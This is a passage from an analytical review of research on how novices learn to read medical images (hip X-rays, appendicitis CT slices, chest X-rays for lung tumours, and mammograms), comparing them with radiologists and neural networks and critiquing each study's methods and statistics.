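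The difficulty of the task depends heavily on the mix of fractures, even for one bone seen from one angle. In *Hip fracture or not?*, readers detected one obvious fracture 98.3% of the time, but detected one occult fracture, in which the broken parts had not shifted, only 13.6% of the time. A set with more occult fractures would lower everyone's accuracy and might separate radiologists from novices more clearly.

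Clinical work also differs from the test in that nobody tells the radiologist what to look for. In *Radiology resident competency in orthopedic trauma detection in simulated on-call scenarios* (2025), residents worked through 65 simulated emergency cases, including a femoral neck fracture. According to AuntMinnie's *Rad residents need more orthopedic trauma interpretation training*, 316 residents averaged 2.48 points out of 10 on that case, and 66% made critical errors. They lost most of the points by missing findings. Examiners graded written reports on CT scans, so the scores are not directly comparable with yes-or-no accuracy on X-rays. Still, a resident who does well when asked whether a hip is broken may do badly when asked what, if anything, is wrong with the patient.

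### Later studies

No independent group seems to have repeated the Melbourne experiments with untrained adults. Adams and colleagues compared the novices' existing results with those of two neural networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which they trained on the same X-rays.

| Training images | Top novices | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87.6% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| 640 | 90.5% | 89.4% | 94.4% |

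The best people learned about as much from a few hundred images as the networks did. After training on 640 images, GoogLeNet scored four points higher than the best people, but its test had only 160 images, so the gap could be chance. Both networks were already several years old. For a distinction that people and networks can both make, the best human learners need no more examples than a network of that generation.

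Marris and colleagues called the hip task very simple and tried a harder one, grading the amount of fat in a liver from ultrasound images on a seven-point scale. Ninety novices practised on 400 trials over four sessions. They improved by about 0.7 of a grade on average but remained much less accurate than the experts. Their error fell significantly only within the first session. It averaged 1.36 grades over the last 20 trials of that session, then 1.16, 1.11 and 1.07 at the same point in the next three. This may be a plateau or just slow progress, since the error was still falling. The liver task also had no objective answer. The correct grade was the experts' average opinion, which gave the experts an advantage over anyone learning to imitate them.

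In two studies from 2026, doctors trained on a much larger collection, 1,609 X-ray cases of children's bones and joints in six regions of the body. In *Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiograph Interpretation Among Orthopaedic Surgery Postgraduate Trainees* (Starvaggi, Bouchard and colleagues, 2026), 115 trainee orthopaedic surgeons decided whether each case showed a fracture or dislocation, marked where it was and judged how urgent it was. They got feedback on every case and aimed to reach 90% in a region for overall accuracy, the share of injuries detected and the share of normal cases identified as normal. They succeeded in 78% of 246 attempts, after a median of 141 cases and 35 minutes. Accuracy rose from 84.4% on the first 25 cases to 94.9% on the last 25.

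The final figure probably overstates the trainees' skill, because they stopped when they reached the standard, so for many of them the last 25 cases fell within a good run. There was no separate test on new cases, no control group and no check on retention. The differences between regions are more informative. Trainees who reached the standard needed a median of 95 cases for the pelvis and femur, the fewest of any region, and 433 for the ankle and foot. If adult bones are similar, Melbourne's figure of about 1,100 comes from one of the easier parts of the skeleton, and it would be a mistake to apply it to X-rays in general.

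*Optimizing Radiology Resident Competency in Pediatric Musculoskeletal Radiograph Interpretation* (Boutis, Doria and colleagues, 2026) found a similar speed among 100 radiology trainees on the same cases: 77.5% reached the standard in at least one region, in a median of 173 cases or about 42 minutes. Yet the pelvis accounted for 39 of the 171 dangerous injuries they missed, second only to the elbow. Trainees can therefore reach 90% quickly in a region and still miss dangerous injuries there. Both studies trained doctors who already knew the anatomy and started well above chance, so they are better evidence that practice speeds up medical training than evidence about complete beginners.

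The Melbourne novices were shown arrows pointing to each fracture they missed. Whoever placed the arrows had to know where the fractures were. With a visual concept discovered by a machine, only the network could show learners where to look. In *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried using a network to teach this way, although the distinction it taught was one doctors already knew. They trained the network on 3,605 pelvic X-rays. It was 91% accurate on new ones, and its heat maps, which highlight the parts of the image that contributed most to its decision, picked out 95.9% of the fracture sites.

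Thirty medical students then completed a randomised trial, which began with a test of 100 X-rays. A week later, half of them judged another 100 with the network's heat maps beside the images, and after one more week they took a final test without help. Their accuracy rose from 75.7% on the first test to 84.9% on the last. The control group, which took only those two tests, went from 75.9% to 78.7%. The network showed a heat map only when it classified a hip as broken, so the maps revealed its answer, right or wrong, as well as the location of the suspected fracture.

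The trial is encouraging but small, and the difference in improvement was only just significant (p = 0.042). The controls also had no practice session in the middle week. Another 100 X-rays with the correct answers but no heat maps might have helped them just as much, so it is unclear whether the students learned from the heat maps or only from the network's answers. A chest X-ray trial described in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* found no significant benefit from an AI assistant, but its students practised on only 15 cases, and the software had to detect many findings and was less accurate.

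## Appendicitis on CT and lung tumours on chest X-rays

Cheng and colleagues used a neural network's heat maps to teach medical students about hip fractures, but could not separate the benefit of showing the students where a fracture was from the benefit of giving them more answers. Johnston, Ji and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Perceptual Learning of Appendicitis Diagnosis in Radiological Images*, using CT scans of the abdomen. Students learned to recognise appendicitis moderately well when an arrow marked the appendix after each answer, but hardly at all when they were told only whether they had been right. Even with the arrow, they finished far behind radiologists.

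### Learning from single CT slices

A CT scan shows the body as a stack of cross-sections. For each of 200 patients, half with appendicitis and half with a normal appendix, a radiologist picked the slice that best showed the appendix. People then judged one slice at a time, with no time limit. Because radiologists normally scroll through the whole stack, the researchers first checked that single slices were enough for experts. Twelve abdominal radiologists, eight of whom averaged 18 years' experience, reached a d′ of 2.91 without feedback, or about 93% correct.

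The novices began with a ten-minute slideshow on where the appendix usually lies and how appendicitis typically looks on CT. They then went through 160 of the slices once a day for five days, a total of 800 trials in about two hours. After each answer, a message and a beep indicated whether they were right, and a green arrow pointed to the appendix, healthy or inflamed. On the sixth day they judged the 40 slices the researchers had held back.

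Sixty-two students enrolled, and the researchers excluded 13 who did not finish or did not seem to be following the instructions. The other 49 reached an average d′ of 0.97, or about 69% correct. Six members of the researchers' laboratory, who were used to vision experiments but had never learned to read scans, reached 1.59, or about 79%. They may have benefited from that experience, or just tried harder than the students, who were working for course credit. Either way, people can score higher than 0.97 with this training.

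| Group | People | Practised slices | New slices | Upside-down slices | Left–right flipped slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (no training) | 12 | – | 2.91 | 3.60 | 3.59 |
| Laboratory members | 6 | 1.59 | 2.07 | – | – |
| Students, answer and arrow | 49 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Students, answer only | 14 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

(All scores are d′.)

Nobody tested the novices before training. The fitted learning curves start at 0 by assumption, as if the novices had learned nothing usable from the slideshow. They probably did not learn much from it, because the students in the bottom row watched the same slideshow and ended at only 0.33.

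The skill transferred well to new patients. The students did slightly better on the 40 new slices than on the practised ones, and the margin of error rules out a loss of more than about 0.25. But every student saw the same 40 new slices, so if those happened to be easier, they could have hidden a small loss.

The students also coped with flipped slices. This is more surprising, because Guo and colleagues' monkeys lost nearly all their skill when the hidden line was turned by 90°. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the varied training slices made the difference. The position of the appendix differed from patient to patient, as did the severity of any inflammation, whereas many laboratory tasks repeat the same two patterns thousands of times. This explanation is plausible, but the flipped test was easier than it looks, because at least half of its 80 slices were mirror images of ones the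 students had already seen five times. The flipped slices came from the same 200 patients, and the researchers had held back only 40 of the original slices from training.

The researchers found a correlation of only 0.22 between how often the students and the radiologists got each practised slice right. For the chick sexers and the novices who had read a page of instructions, it was 0.82. The low correlation is only weak evidence that the students relied on different cues from the radiologists, because the 12 radiologists made only about one error per slice between them, and scores that vary so little can hardly correlate strongly with anything. Biederman and Shiffrar's professionals got 28% of their pictures wrong, so their scores had much more room to vary. The slices that every radiologist got right and most students got wrong are more informative, because they show that the images contained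 evidence the students missed.

### Answers with and without locations

The 14 students in the answer-only group had the same slideshow, slices and number of trials as the 49 students who were shown the arrow, but they didn't see it. Their final d′ of 0.33 corresponds to about 57% correct. This was only just significantly above chance (p = 0.036) and far below the score of the 49 (p = 0.002).

On new slices, the answer-only group scored 0.52, which was not significantly above chance. Johnston and colleagues suggest that these students' learning may have been specific to the slices they had practised on. With so few people, the margin of error on that score runs from about −0.2 to 1.2, so it is compatible with both no transfer and the 1.18 that the other students reached. The difference between the groups on new slices is only about 1.6 standard errors. The students were also not randomly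 assigned, because the answer-only group took part in a separate, later experiment. Still, the answer-only group scored lower on all four kinds of slice, by at least 0.6, so the arrow very probably helped.

An arrow pointing to the appendix should help because the appendix takes up a small part of the slice, and a student has to find it before learning anything about it. Suppose a student looks in the right place on one trial in ten. On the other nine, they find out whether the patient had appendicitis just after studying tissue that looks the same in the sick and the healthy. According to the reweighting account of perceptual learning, each of those nine trials shifts weight among features that carry no information about the disease. The student also can't tell which trial was useful, because half of their guesses will be right even when they look in the wrong place. With the arrow, every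 trial shows the student the tissue that the answer depends on, and normal slices teach as much as abnormal ones. Waite and colleagues describe a similar effect of attention in simpler laboratory tasks, where attending to a location, even without looking directly at it, made learning possible when the same amount of training without attention had failed.

In the hip-fracture study, Chen and colleagues showed novices arrows marking the fracture after wrong answers, on images already cropped to the hip. The study is therefore no evidence that people can learn to read X-rays from labels alone. Johnston and colleagues mistakenly wrote that its novices got only right-or-wrong feedback. They thought this was enough because a femur is easier to identify on an X-ray than an appendix on a CT slice.

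Labels alone did work in the liver ultrasound study, in which learners were told only the correct grade after each answer. In a follow-up with 200 new people and 90 training trials, Marris and colleagues also gave about half of them arrows, circles and short descriptions for three features that radiologists use, such as the brightness of the lines around the blood vessels. These people improved no more than those who got only the grade (p = 0.45). The researchers point out that an appendix is in one place, whereas judging the fat in a liver means weighing several cues in several places. They also suspect that their three features may not have been diagnostic enough. Marking the location should help most when there is a single small thing to find.

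This distinction matters for machine-discovered visual concepts because a trainer would at first have only labels. Labels may be enough if the difference is spread across the image. But if it lies in one small place that moves from image to image, people could practise for hours and learn almost nothing, even if they could see the difference clearly once somebody pointed to it.

### Starting with easy images

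Since learners seem to need easy images early on, putting all the easy ones first might help. Johnston and colleagues tried this with 12 more students, who got the arrow. They classed each practice slice as easy or hard by how well the 49 earlier students had done on it by the end of training. The new students saw the easy half in the first two sessions, a mixture in the third, and the hard half in the last two.

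This order did not help. The new students reached a d′ of 1.63 on the easy slices and 0.41 on the hard ones, compared with 1.72 and 0.57 for the earlier students, who had seen everything in random order. Neither difference was significant. The experiment was small, but its margin of error makes a benefit of more than about 0.35 on the hard slices unlikely.

The researchers suggest that easy and hard slices may call for different rules. When people judge the tilt of a line, a 15° tilt and a 1° tilt differ only in size, so practising on the easy one teaches the rule for the hard one. Appendicitis varies in several ways at once, so a rule that works on obvious cases may fail on difficult ones. A random order may also already contain enough easy images, which would remove any conflict with the hip study, whose second group did badly after practising on only hard images. The split into two halves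 was also crude and ignored how each student was doing, so better-tailored training might still help.

The paper reports one apparent harm from the easy-first order, a lower "learning rate", but it defines the rate as the base-2 logarithm of a time constant, so a lower rate means faster learning. Converted back, the time constants were roughly 40 trials for easy slices and 45 for hard ones in the easy-first group, against 120 and 810 in the random-order group. Even so, the easy-first students may not have learned the hard slices any better. They had practised for two days before seeing them, and if the fitted curve for hard slices also starts at 0, any skill they already had would look like very rapid learning.

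### Lung tumours

People start above chance on hip fractures, and the appendicitis study did not measure how well participants did before training. Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, chose a task that they could show beginners were unable to do. They tested 60 young adults on chest X-rays from a Japanese database, 80 with a single tumour and 80 without. Before training, the average d′ on whole X-rays was about 0, which is chance.

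People trained on four consecutive days, with 180 trials a day. On each trial, they saw two X-rays side by side and clicked on the one they thought had the tumour. A red frame then marked the correct one. Next, they clicked where they thought the tumour was, and a red outline showed its true position. Before and after training, they judged single X-rays without feedback, including some that were not used in training.

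After the 720 trials, d′ on these untrained X-rays averaged about 0.81 overall, or about 66% correct on single images. The four groups' averages ranged from 0.66 to 1.01. The most trustworthy is 0.74, from the largest group (24 people), which took only two tests, with different untrained X-rays in each. The other groups took a test after every day of training, and some untrained X-rays came up in more than one test.

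Some people practised on 30 X-rays of each kind, seeing each one 24 times, and the rest practised on 60 of each kind, seeing each one 12 times. Both groups scored about 0.8 on new X-rays. This agrees with the hip study's finding that repeating images does no harm, and extends it to much heavier repetition. But the group with 30 of each kind scored about 1.3 on the X-rays they had practised. Much of that extra 0.5 must have come from remembering particular X-rays, so a trainer who repeats a small collection many times cannot judge progress from the training scores.

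It is uncertain whether showing images in pairs helped. Marris and colleagues trained 71 people to compare livers side by side, and their grading improved by about a third of a grade, roughly half as much as that of people who had practised grading one liver at a time. But the comparison group saw only two views of each liver instead of four, and had not practised grading, the task they were tested on.

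### The subtlest tumours

The database rates each tumour from 1, the most subtle, to 5, the most obvious. After four days of training, people called 66% of the most obvious new tumours abnormal, then 60%, 54% and 49% at the next three levels, and 41% of the subtlest. They also called 41% of the normal X-rays abnormal, so Sha and colleagues detected no benefit from training for the subtlest tumours.

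This is weak evidence for a limit. Only six of the 80 tumours were in the subtlest group, so each person judged one or two new ones at the end. If the true hit rate were 50%, the measured rate could easily be 41% by chance.

The percentages also fit poorly with the paper's other results. Weighted by the number of tumours at each level, they give an overall hit rate of 55%. With 41% false alarms, that implies a d′ of about 0.36, whereas the average for whole X-rays was 0.81. Differences between individuals are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The percentages may include tests in which people saw only part of an X-ray, where they did much worse. If so, people could have done somewhat better than chance on the subtlest tumours in whole X-rays.

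### What the learners were looking at

The researchers used partial images to test which part of the X-ray people had learned to use. One kind was a square as wide as the tumour, and another was the X-ray with that square removed. For comparison, the researchers cut squares of the same size and position from normal X-rays. The table gives average d′ before and after training, weighted by the number of people in each experiment.

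| What people saw | Practised X-rays | New X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.04 → 1.08 | −0.02 → 0.81 |
| Small square only | 0.04 → 0.32 | 0.07 → 0.27 |
| Everything except the square | 0.03 → 0.62 | 0.16 → 0.19 |

With the tumour removed, people could still classify many of the X-rays they had practised on, but not new ones. They had evidently memorised features of particular pictures, such as a slightly darker rib cage. They had not learned to detect a global signal of abnormality, which is information spread over the image that reveals disease even when no lesion is visible. Radiologists seem to detect such a signal in mammograms. The small square on its own did not help people much either.

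In one experiment, 12 people also saw a square twice as wide. They improved significantly on this larger square, and about as much for new X-rays as for practised ones. Sha and colleagues conclude that the main cue was contrast between the tumour and the tissue immediately around it. It would make sense for a tumour to be hard to recognise without its surroundings, because it is only slightly lighter than they are, and the lightness of lung tissue varies across an X-ray and between patients.

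The reported tumour sizes may be wrong, however. The paper gives an average diameter of 18.4 pixels, or 3.2 mm, but *Automated chest screening based on a hybrid model of transfer learning* reports that nodules in the same database range from 5 to 40 mm. The paper may have reported sizes in millimetres as pixels. If so, a typical tumour was about 18 mm across, and even the larger square, at about 6.4 mm, would have fitted inside it. People would then have done better with the larger square because it showed more of the tumour, not because it showed the surroundings.

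People could not detect the tumour in the rest of the X-ray, which counts against this explanation. If the small square had removed only the middle of the tumour, most of it would have remained visible, and people should have been able to detect it. Contrast with the surroundings is still the likelier explanation, but someone should check the measurements before relying on it. Under either explanation, the people who saw the larger square were using information from a tiny part of the X-ray.

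### Too little practice, or a limit?

The appendicitis students practised for about two hours and the lung learners for four sessions, so it is not surprising that they did not match people who read scans for a living. The lung learners also seem to have still been improving when training ended. Three groups (36 people) took a test after every session, and their average d′ on untrained X-rays was 0.56, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.85. These scores are noisy but show no sign of a plateau.

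With more practice on the same 160 appendicitis slices, students would probably have narrowed their gap with the radiologists on the hard slices but improved little on the easy ones. The fitted curve for the hard slices has a time constant of 810 trials, so after 800 trials students had covered at most 63% of the distance to their asymptote. If the curve is the right shape, their d′ of 0.57 should have kept rising to 0.9 or more. On the easy slices, the time constant was about 120 trials, and students had practically finished learning at a d′ of 1.72. The radiologists' d′ was 2.91 on easy and hard slices together.

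The gap on easy slices may have several causes. The laboratory members' better scores suggest that effort or experience with such tasks plays a part. A collection of more than 160 patients might also help, since radiologists see many more than that. Or the radiologists may know things that can't be learned just by looking at images. Marris and colleagues asked their experts how they graded livers, and found that the experts reasoned from how ultrasound works. For example, an expert might notice from the blood vessels that the machine's gain (its amplification) was too high, and then discount the brightness of the tissue. The researchers could not tell whether their learners fell short because they lacked such knowledge or practice.

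Practice on single slices also leaves out the task of finding the right slice in a full scan. A radiologist had already done this for the students, and it is unknown whether they could have done it themselves. Half of their patients had appendicitis, a far higher proportion than a radiologist would see.

If there is a real limit on what people can learn to see, it is most likely with the subtlest lung tumours. CT scans had confirmed the nodules in the Japanese database, and a nodule that is clear on CT may leave hardly any trace on an X-ray. Even good readers struggle with the subtlest nodules. In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026) had nine untrained people and 17 radiologists and residents search 148 X-rays from this database, each containing one nodule. The 12 most accurate readers did significantly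 better than everyone else at every level of difficulty except the subtlest, which had 25 X-rays.

But specialised experience may help even there. *The impact of radiology expertise upon the localization of subtle pulmonary lesions* (Robinson, Brennan and colleagues, 2016) compared five chest specialists with five other radiologists on 40 X-rays, 19 of which contained a nodule. The specialists found 48% of the nodules and the others found 39%. The specialists also did better on the extremely subtle nodules, which they found almost as often as those one level less subtle. But the 19 nodules were spread over several levels of subtlety, so this last comparison is based on few cases. These results also leave out false alarms, so the specialists may have been more willing to report a nodule rather than better at seeing one.

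## Breast cancer in mammograms, with and without a visible lesion

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists search it for several kinds of lesion, including calcifications (tight groups of tiny white specks), masses, and architectural distortions, in which lines of tissue radiate from a point. People with no medical training have learned to find such lesions within a few hours, sometimes from right-or-wrong feedback alone. Radiologists can also look at a mammogram of a woman's healthy breast and tell, somewhat better than chance, whether she has cancer. They don't know what in the image indicates cancer, so they can't point it out to a learner. A teacher would have only labels to work with, as with many visual concepts discovered by machines. The evidence that novices can learn this signal is much weaker than the evidence that they can learn to find visible lesions.

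### White specks and dark specks

Davies, Sowden and colleagues (1994) found in *Expertise in categorizing mammograms* that untrained people could classify mammograms well above chance after a few hours' practice. Members of the same group then tried to work out where in the visual system such learning happens. In *Acquiring skill at medical image inspection*, Sowden, Davies and colleagues (1997) trained 12 people for four days to find calcifications, half on mammograms in one contrast and half on the negatives, in which light and dark are reversed. On the fifth day, the two groups swapped image types. Some cells early in the visual pathway respond to light marks on a dark ground and others to dark marks on a light ground, so anything learned at that stage should be lost in the swap. After the swap, people kept only part of their improvement, and another 12 people, who had practised finding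 discs in an artificial test image, kept none.

The researchers concluded that some of the learning happened early in visual processing, but the reweighting account explains the result just as well. If training leads a later stage to give more weight to the channels that respond to white specks, those weights don't help when the specks are black.

In a further experiment by Sowden, Davies and Roling (2000), people saw the same 60 mammograms three times a day for four days. Each mammogram contained a cluster of calcifications, and people clicked where they thought it was and then found out whether they were right. Chen and colleagues put the gain at 17% after three days, but DiGirolamo and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, put it at 10% after four. On the fifth day, with the contrast reversed, people did better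 than on the first day but worse than on the fourth.

By then they had seen each picture 12 times. Anyone who remembered that the specks in a certain breast were near the top would still have known where they were when the picture was shown in negative. They may therefore have kept their memory of the 60 pictures and lost the perceptual learning. Because the experiment used no new mammograms, it can't set a lower bound on how well people can learn to find calcifications.

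### Training with and without locations

A later experiment at Brown University used new mammograms at every stage. *Visual perceptual learning of mammographic lesions* (Frank, 2020) provides the data, and *A behavioral training protocol using visual perceptual learning* (Frank, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. The 72 college-age participants read slides explaining what one kind of lesion looks like. Half learned calcifications and half learned distortions. They judged 40 mammograms without feedback, practised on 50 a day for three days, and then judged another 40. They could zoom in and take as long as they liked. To score a hit, they had to click on the lesion as well as report it.

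Within each half, 12 people got no feedback during practice. Another 12 got what the researchers call partial feedback, a written message about whether their answer was right. The last 12 got detailed feedback, which was the same message plus a second look at the mammogram with a yellow circle around any lesion.

| Lesion | Feedback in practice | Significant improvement | Improvement kept after six months |
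|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications | None | No | – |
| Calcifications | Answer only | Yes | No |
| Calcifications | Answer and location | Yes | Yes |
| Distortions | None | No | – |
| Distortions | Answer only | No | – |
| Distortions | Answer and location | Yes | Partly |

With detailed feedback, the calcification group's average hits rose from 2.83 to 4.58, and its false alarms fell from 1.83 to 0.92. The distortion group's hits rose from 1.92 to 4.33, and its false alarms fell from 6.00 to 2.08, the largest change in the experiment. Before training, people saw spokes in a lot of healthy tissue, so much of what they learned must have been what a normal breast looks like.

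Nine people from each of these two groups returned for a retest six months later, with no practice in between. The calcification group showed no measurable decline. The distortion group had declined but still scored well above its starting level. This is impressive for 150 practice trials, although everyone reread the slides before the retest.

The experiment doesn't establish that people cannot learn distortions from labels alone. Most of the mammograms were normal, so each person practised on fewer than 75 lesions, and a modest improvement is easy to miss with groups of 12. Marking the location helped in the appendicitis study too, but neither experiment shows how much people would learn without it over several thousand trials. *Role of feedback in learning of screening mammography* (Pauli and Sowden, 1997) also found that feedback rich in information about the target worked best, though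 it used artificial displays of visual noise.

The calcification group with answer-only feedback may also have lost less skill than it appears. Its members spent about 16 seconds on each mammogram in the first test, 10 in the second and only 7 six months later, when the group with detailed feedback was still spending 17. Calcifications are tiny and finding them takes patient zooming, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been haste. Haste does not explain why the answer-only distortion group failed to learn, however, because its members took about 14 seconds per mammogram both before and after training.

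### Labels alone can be enough

Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, got much better results with labels. The "deep learning" in the title was done by people, who learned from labelled examples as a network does. In the main experiment, 14 novices looked at one mammogram at a time for as long as they wanted and decided whether it showed cancer. They heard a sound only if they were correct. They practised in blocks of 48 trials until their d′ had been at least 1.35 for three consecutive blocks. This took about 600 trials on average (range 288 to 936), and their final d′ was about 2.5.

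The mammograms without cancer were harder to distinguish from those with cancer than in most such experiments, because they all came from women whom doctors had called back for a suspicious finding that turned out to be benign. The novices therefore could not succeed just by noticing something suspicious. They did about equally well whether the cancer was a mass or a group of calcifications.

Even so, a d′ of 2.5 is suspiciously high. Radiologists with unlimited time have scored about 1.9 on a different set of mammograms. Hegdé chose cancers with conspicuous lesions, at least 200 pixels across at the narrowest point, which would have made the task easier. The collection also held two views of each breast, and the 48 test images were chosen at random, so participants may have seen some of the test breasts from the other angle during training. Four people dropped out of the series of experiments,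 and they may have been among the slower learners. The result still shows that people can learn to recognise an obvious cancer from labels. It fits with the experiment at Brown if people without location feedback mainly need larger lesions and more practice. In a smaller follow-up, 11 people also saw the outline of the lesion after each answer, which seemed to help further.

Pigeons are a purer test of learning from labels, because they can't be given a verbal explanation of what a tumour is. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, rewarded the birds with food for correct choices. The pigeons learned to tell malignant from benign breast tissue in microscope images. They also learned to recognise calcifications in small patches cut from mammograms, including patches they had never seen. Imaging Technology News (2015) reported that the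 birds, like people, found suspicious masses much harder to classify. They memorised the masses they had trained on but performed at chance on new ones.

The reweighting account can explain the difference between the two kinds of lesion. Fairly early stages of vision already pick out white specks, so a pigeon only needs to learn that they matter. Judging whether a mass is malignant depends on its outline and how it disturbs the surrounding tissue, and perhaps no feature available to a pigeon separates malignant masses from benign ones. Hegdé's novices, however, did learn to distinguish cancerous masses from benign findings. The pigeons and novices saw images too different for a strict comparison, but evidently one trained observer can learn a visual distinction that another cannot.

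### Cancer in the opposite breast

In all these experiments, a radiologist could have circled the evidence. But in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) studied what radiologists pick up before they have located an abnormality. They showed mammograms for half a second, long enough for perhaps two deliberate glances, and then covered them with a white outline of the breast. The radiologists rated how abnormal the mammogram had looked on a scale from 0 to 100. When they had seen a whole breast or a pair, they also clicked where they thought the abnormality was. Each of the four experiments had between 9 and 15 radiologists.

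| What the radiologists saw | d′ | Equivalent score in forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| One breast, with a lesion | 1.16 | 79% |
| The opposite breast, without a lesion | 0.59 | 66% |
| A small patch without a lesion, from either breast | 0.33–0.40 | 59–61% |
| Both breasts, unaltered | 1.06 | 77% |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.97 | 75% |
| Both breasts, coarse pattern only | 0.26 | 57% |

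The radiologists' clicks were no more accurate than chance, even when the breast contained a lesion and even when they were confident that something was wrong. In the best condition, 21% of clicks were in the right place. This suggests that they were responding to something spread through the tissue. The second and third rows of the table support that more directly, because those images contained no lesion. However, Carrigan and colleagues (2018) found that after a brief look, radiologists could sometimes tell roughly where a single mass was.

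Evans and colleagues showed fairly convincingly that the radiologists didn't depend on asymmetry between the breasts to do the task, although it may help. A woman's breasts usually look alike, and a mismatch can be a warning sign. But the radiologists could still do the task when they saw only one breast. They could also do it when the two breasts on the screen belonged to different women, though their d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.66 or below.

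Another possible explanation is breast density, the amount of white glandular tissue, which is associated with a higher risk of cancer. Other radiologists rated the density of the same mammograms, and their ratings had almost no correlation with how abnormal the images had looked in half a second. This counts against density but doesn't quite rule it out, because an observer who relied on density alone would have scored about as well on the opposite breast as the radiologists did. The small patches are better evidence against it, because the radiologists scored above chance on them even though density ratings of the patches were useless for telling patients from healthy women.

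The patches also suggest how the signal is distributed. Each showed about an eighth of a breast. If eight patches gave independent evidence, combining them perfectly would multiply d′ by the square root of 8, or about 2.8, raising it from 0.33–0.40 to roughly 0.9–1.1. Evans and colleagues point out that this would be enough to explain the scores on whole breasts with a lesion. But whole breasts without a lesion are the fairer comparison, and on those the radiologists scored only 0.59, which is what two or three independent patches would give. Either much of the evidence in one part of the breast repeats what is in the others, or the radiologists can't take it all in.

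Lack of time is probably not the reason, since Raat found in a doctoral thesis no significant difference between half a second and unlimited viewing. Radiologists seem to get whatever they can from the signal almost at once.

The signal is evidently in the texture, because blurring away the fine detail nearly destroyed it, while removing the coarse pattern made little difference. Raat and Evans followed this up in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* by showing 34 radiologists mammograms filtered in several ways to keep only fine detail. Some of the mammograms were taken before any cancer was visible. Raat reports that certain filters strengthened the signal in the mammograms of women who later developed cancer, although they did not improve performance overall. Researchers have narrowed down where the information is, but they still can't describe it well enough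 to tell a student what to look for. Evans and colleagues wondered whether it was related to the processes that produce spicules, the fine lines that radiate from some tumours, and said that testing this would need a larger set of images.

### Nine sessions of practice on the signal

Radiologists presumably learn to detect the signal from the thousands of mammograms they read each year. Raat and two co-workers at the University of York tested whether novices could learn to do so from labelled images in a few weeks. Nineteen people started the training and 15 finished. It took about nine hours, split into nine online sessions of 720 single-breast mammograms each. Of every 180 mammograms, 72 were normal, 27 had an obvious cancer, 27 had a subtle one such as a distortion, and 54 came from women with cancer but showed no lesion. Those 54 either showed the opposite breast or were taken one to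 six years before the cancer became visible.

After each rating, the novices were told whether the mammogram was normal or abnormal and whether they had been right. They were never told where a lesion was or what kind of image they had seen. Each mammogram stayed on the screen for up to 2.5 seconds at first, and this limit then changed with each novice's performance. After a block with d′ above 0.2, it dropped to 90% of the time the novice had been using, and after a block with d′ below 0.05, it rose by 5%. By the fourth session, everyone's average limit was under 0.6 seconds.

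The novices took the same test before training, immediately after it, and 7 to 10 days later. They saw 200 mammograms not used in training, each for half a second, and received no feedback. Of these, 80 were normal and 120 were abnormal, and half of the abnormal ones had no visible lesion.

| Average of all 15 people | Before training | After training | About a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
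| AUC | 0.582 | 0.589 | 0.568 |
| Criterion (below 0 means a leaning towards "abnormal") | −0.04 | −0.36 | −0.28 |

The clearest change after training was in the participants' criterion, as they called far more mammograms abnormal. The researchers suggest that participants may have minded missing a cancer more than raising a false alarm. A simpler explanation is that 60% of the training mammograms were abnormal, so "abnormal" was the better guess.

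It is doubtful that the novices also became better at telling the images apart. Their d′ rose in 12 of 15 cases, which would be unusual if nothing had changed, but differences between the three tests were not significant across the whole group (p = 0.077). AUC, which does not depend on where people put their cut-off, rose by less than one percentage point, although a rise in d′ from 0.27 to 0.38 should have raised it by about three. The researchers trusted d′ more because they had told people to rate abnormal images above 50. That instruction is a reason to use 50 as the cut-off, but it doesn't explain why a real improvement would leave the ranking of the images almost unchanged.

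Their main claim is about nine people they classed as learners. They correlated each person's d′ with the session number over the nine training sessions, and called the person a learner if the correlation was positive and a non-learner if it was negative. The learners' d′ on the test rose by 0.21 (p = 0.009), with no sign that the gain was smaller for mammograms without a lesion. The non-learners showed no such improvement.

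But a person who learned nothing would have an even chance of a positive correlation, so among 15 such people, nine or more would be classed as "learners" about 30% of the time. To check that the split had not created the effect, the researchers simulated people who rated mammograms at random, divided them in the same way, and found no gain on the test in either group. The simulation shows that splitting people up can't produce the result by itself, but it doesn't account for people having good and bad days. The second test followed the last training session in the same sitting. Somebody who was unusually alert that day would have finished training with a high d′, which makes a positive correlation more likely, and would then have done well on the test too, but would have lost that advantage a week later.

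A week later, the learners were only 0.07 above their starting level, which was not significant. The researchers take this as a sign that the novices had learned a real perceptual skill. They think a simple strategy, such as looking for a certain kind of spot, would have been easy to remember, whereas the visual system has to keep seeing mammograms to stay tuned to their texture. They point out that radiologists who read more mammograms in a year are better at the half-second task, but those with more years of experience are not. This argument is reasonable for radiologists but weaker for the novices, because the loss is also what one would expect if they had learned nothing lasting. Perceptual skills do not generally disappear in a week. The people at Brown who had seen the lesions circled kept their skill for six months after practising on 150 mammograms, whereas these novices had practised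 on 6,480.

The source of the mammograms without a visible lesion may also have affected the results. The normal ones and those of the opposite breast came from a British research database, but those taken before the cancer was visible came from York Hospital. Images from different hospitals can differ in ways unrelated to cancer, such as the make of the machine or the processing. The York images were all abnormal and made up half of the lesion-free cancer cases in the test, so novices could have improved on these cases by learning to recognise York mammograms without realising it.

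The figures for these images are also puzzling. The researchers report that learners reached a final d′ of 0.57 on mammograms without a lesion, close to the 0.59 that radiologists had scored on the opposite breast. The learners' reported average over all kinds of image was 0.43, which implies an average of only about 0.36 for the obvious and subtle cancers. Yet the researchers also report that people did best when there was a lesion to see.

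### The network that struggled

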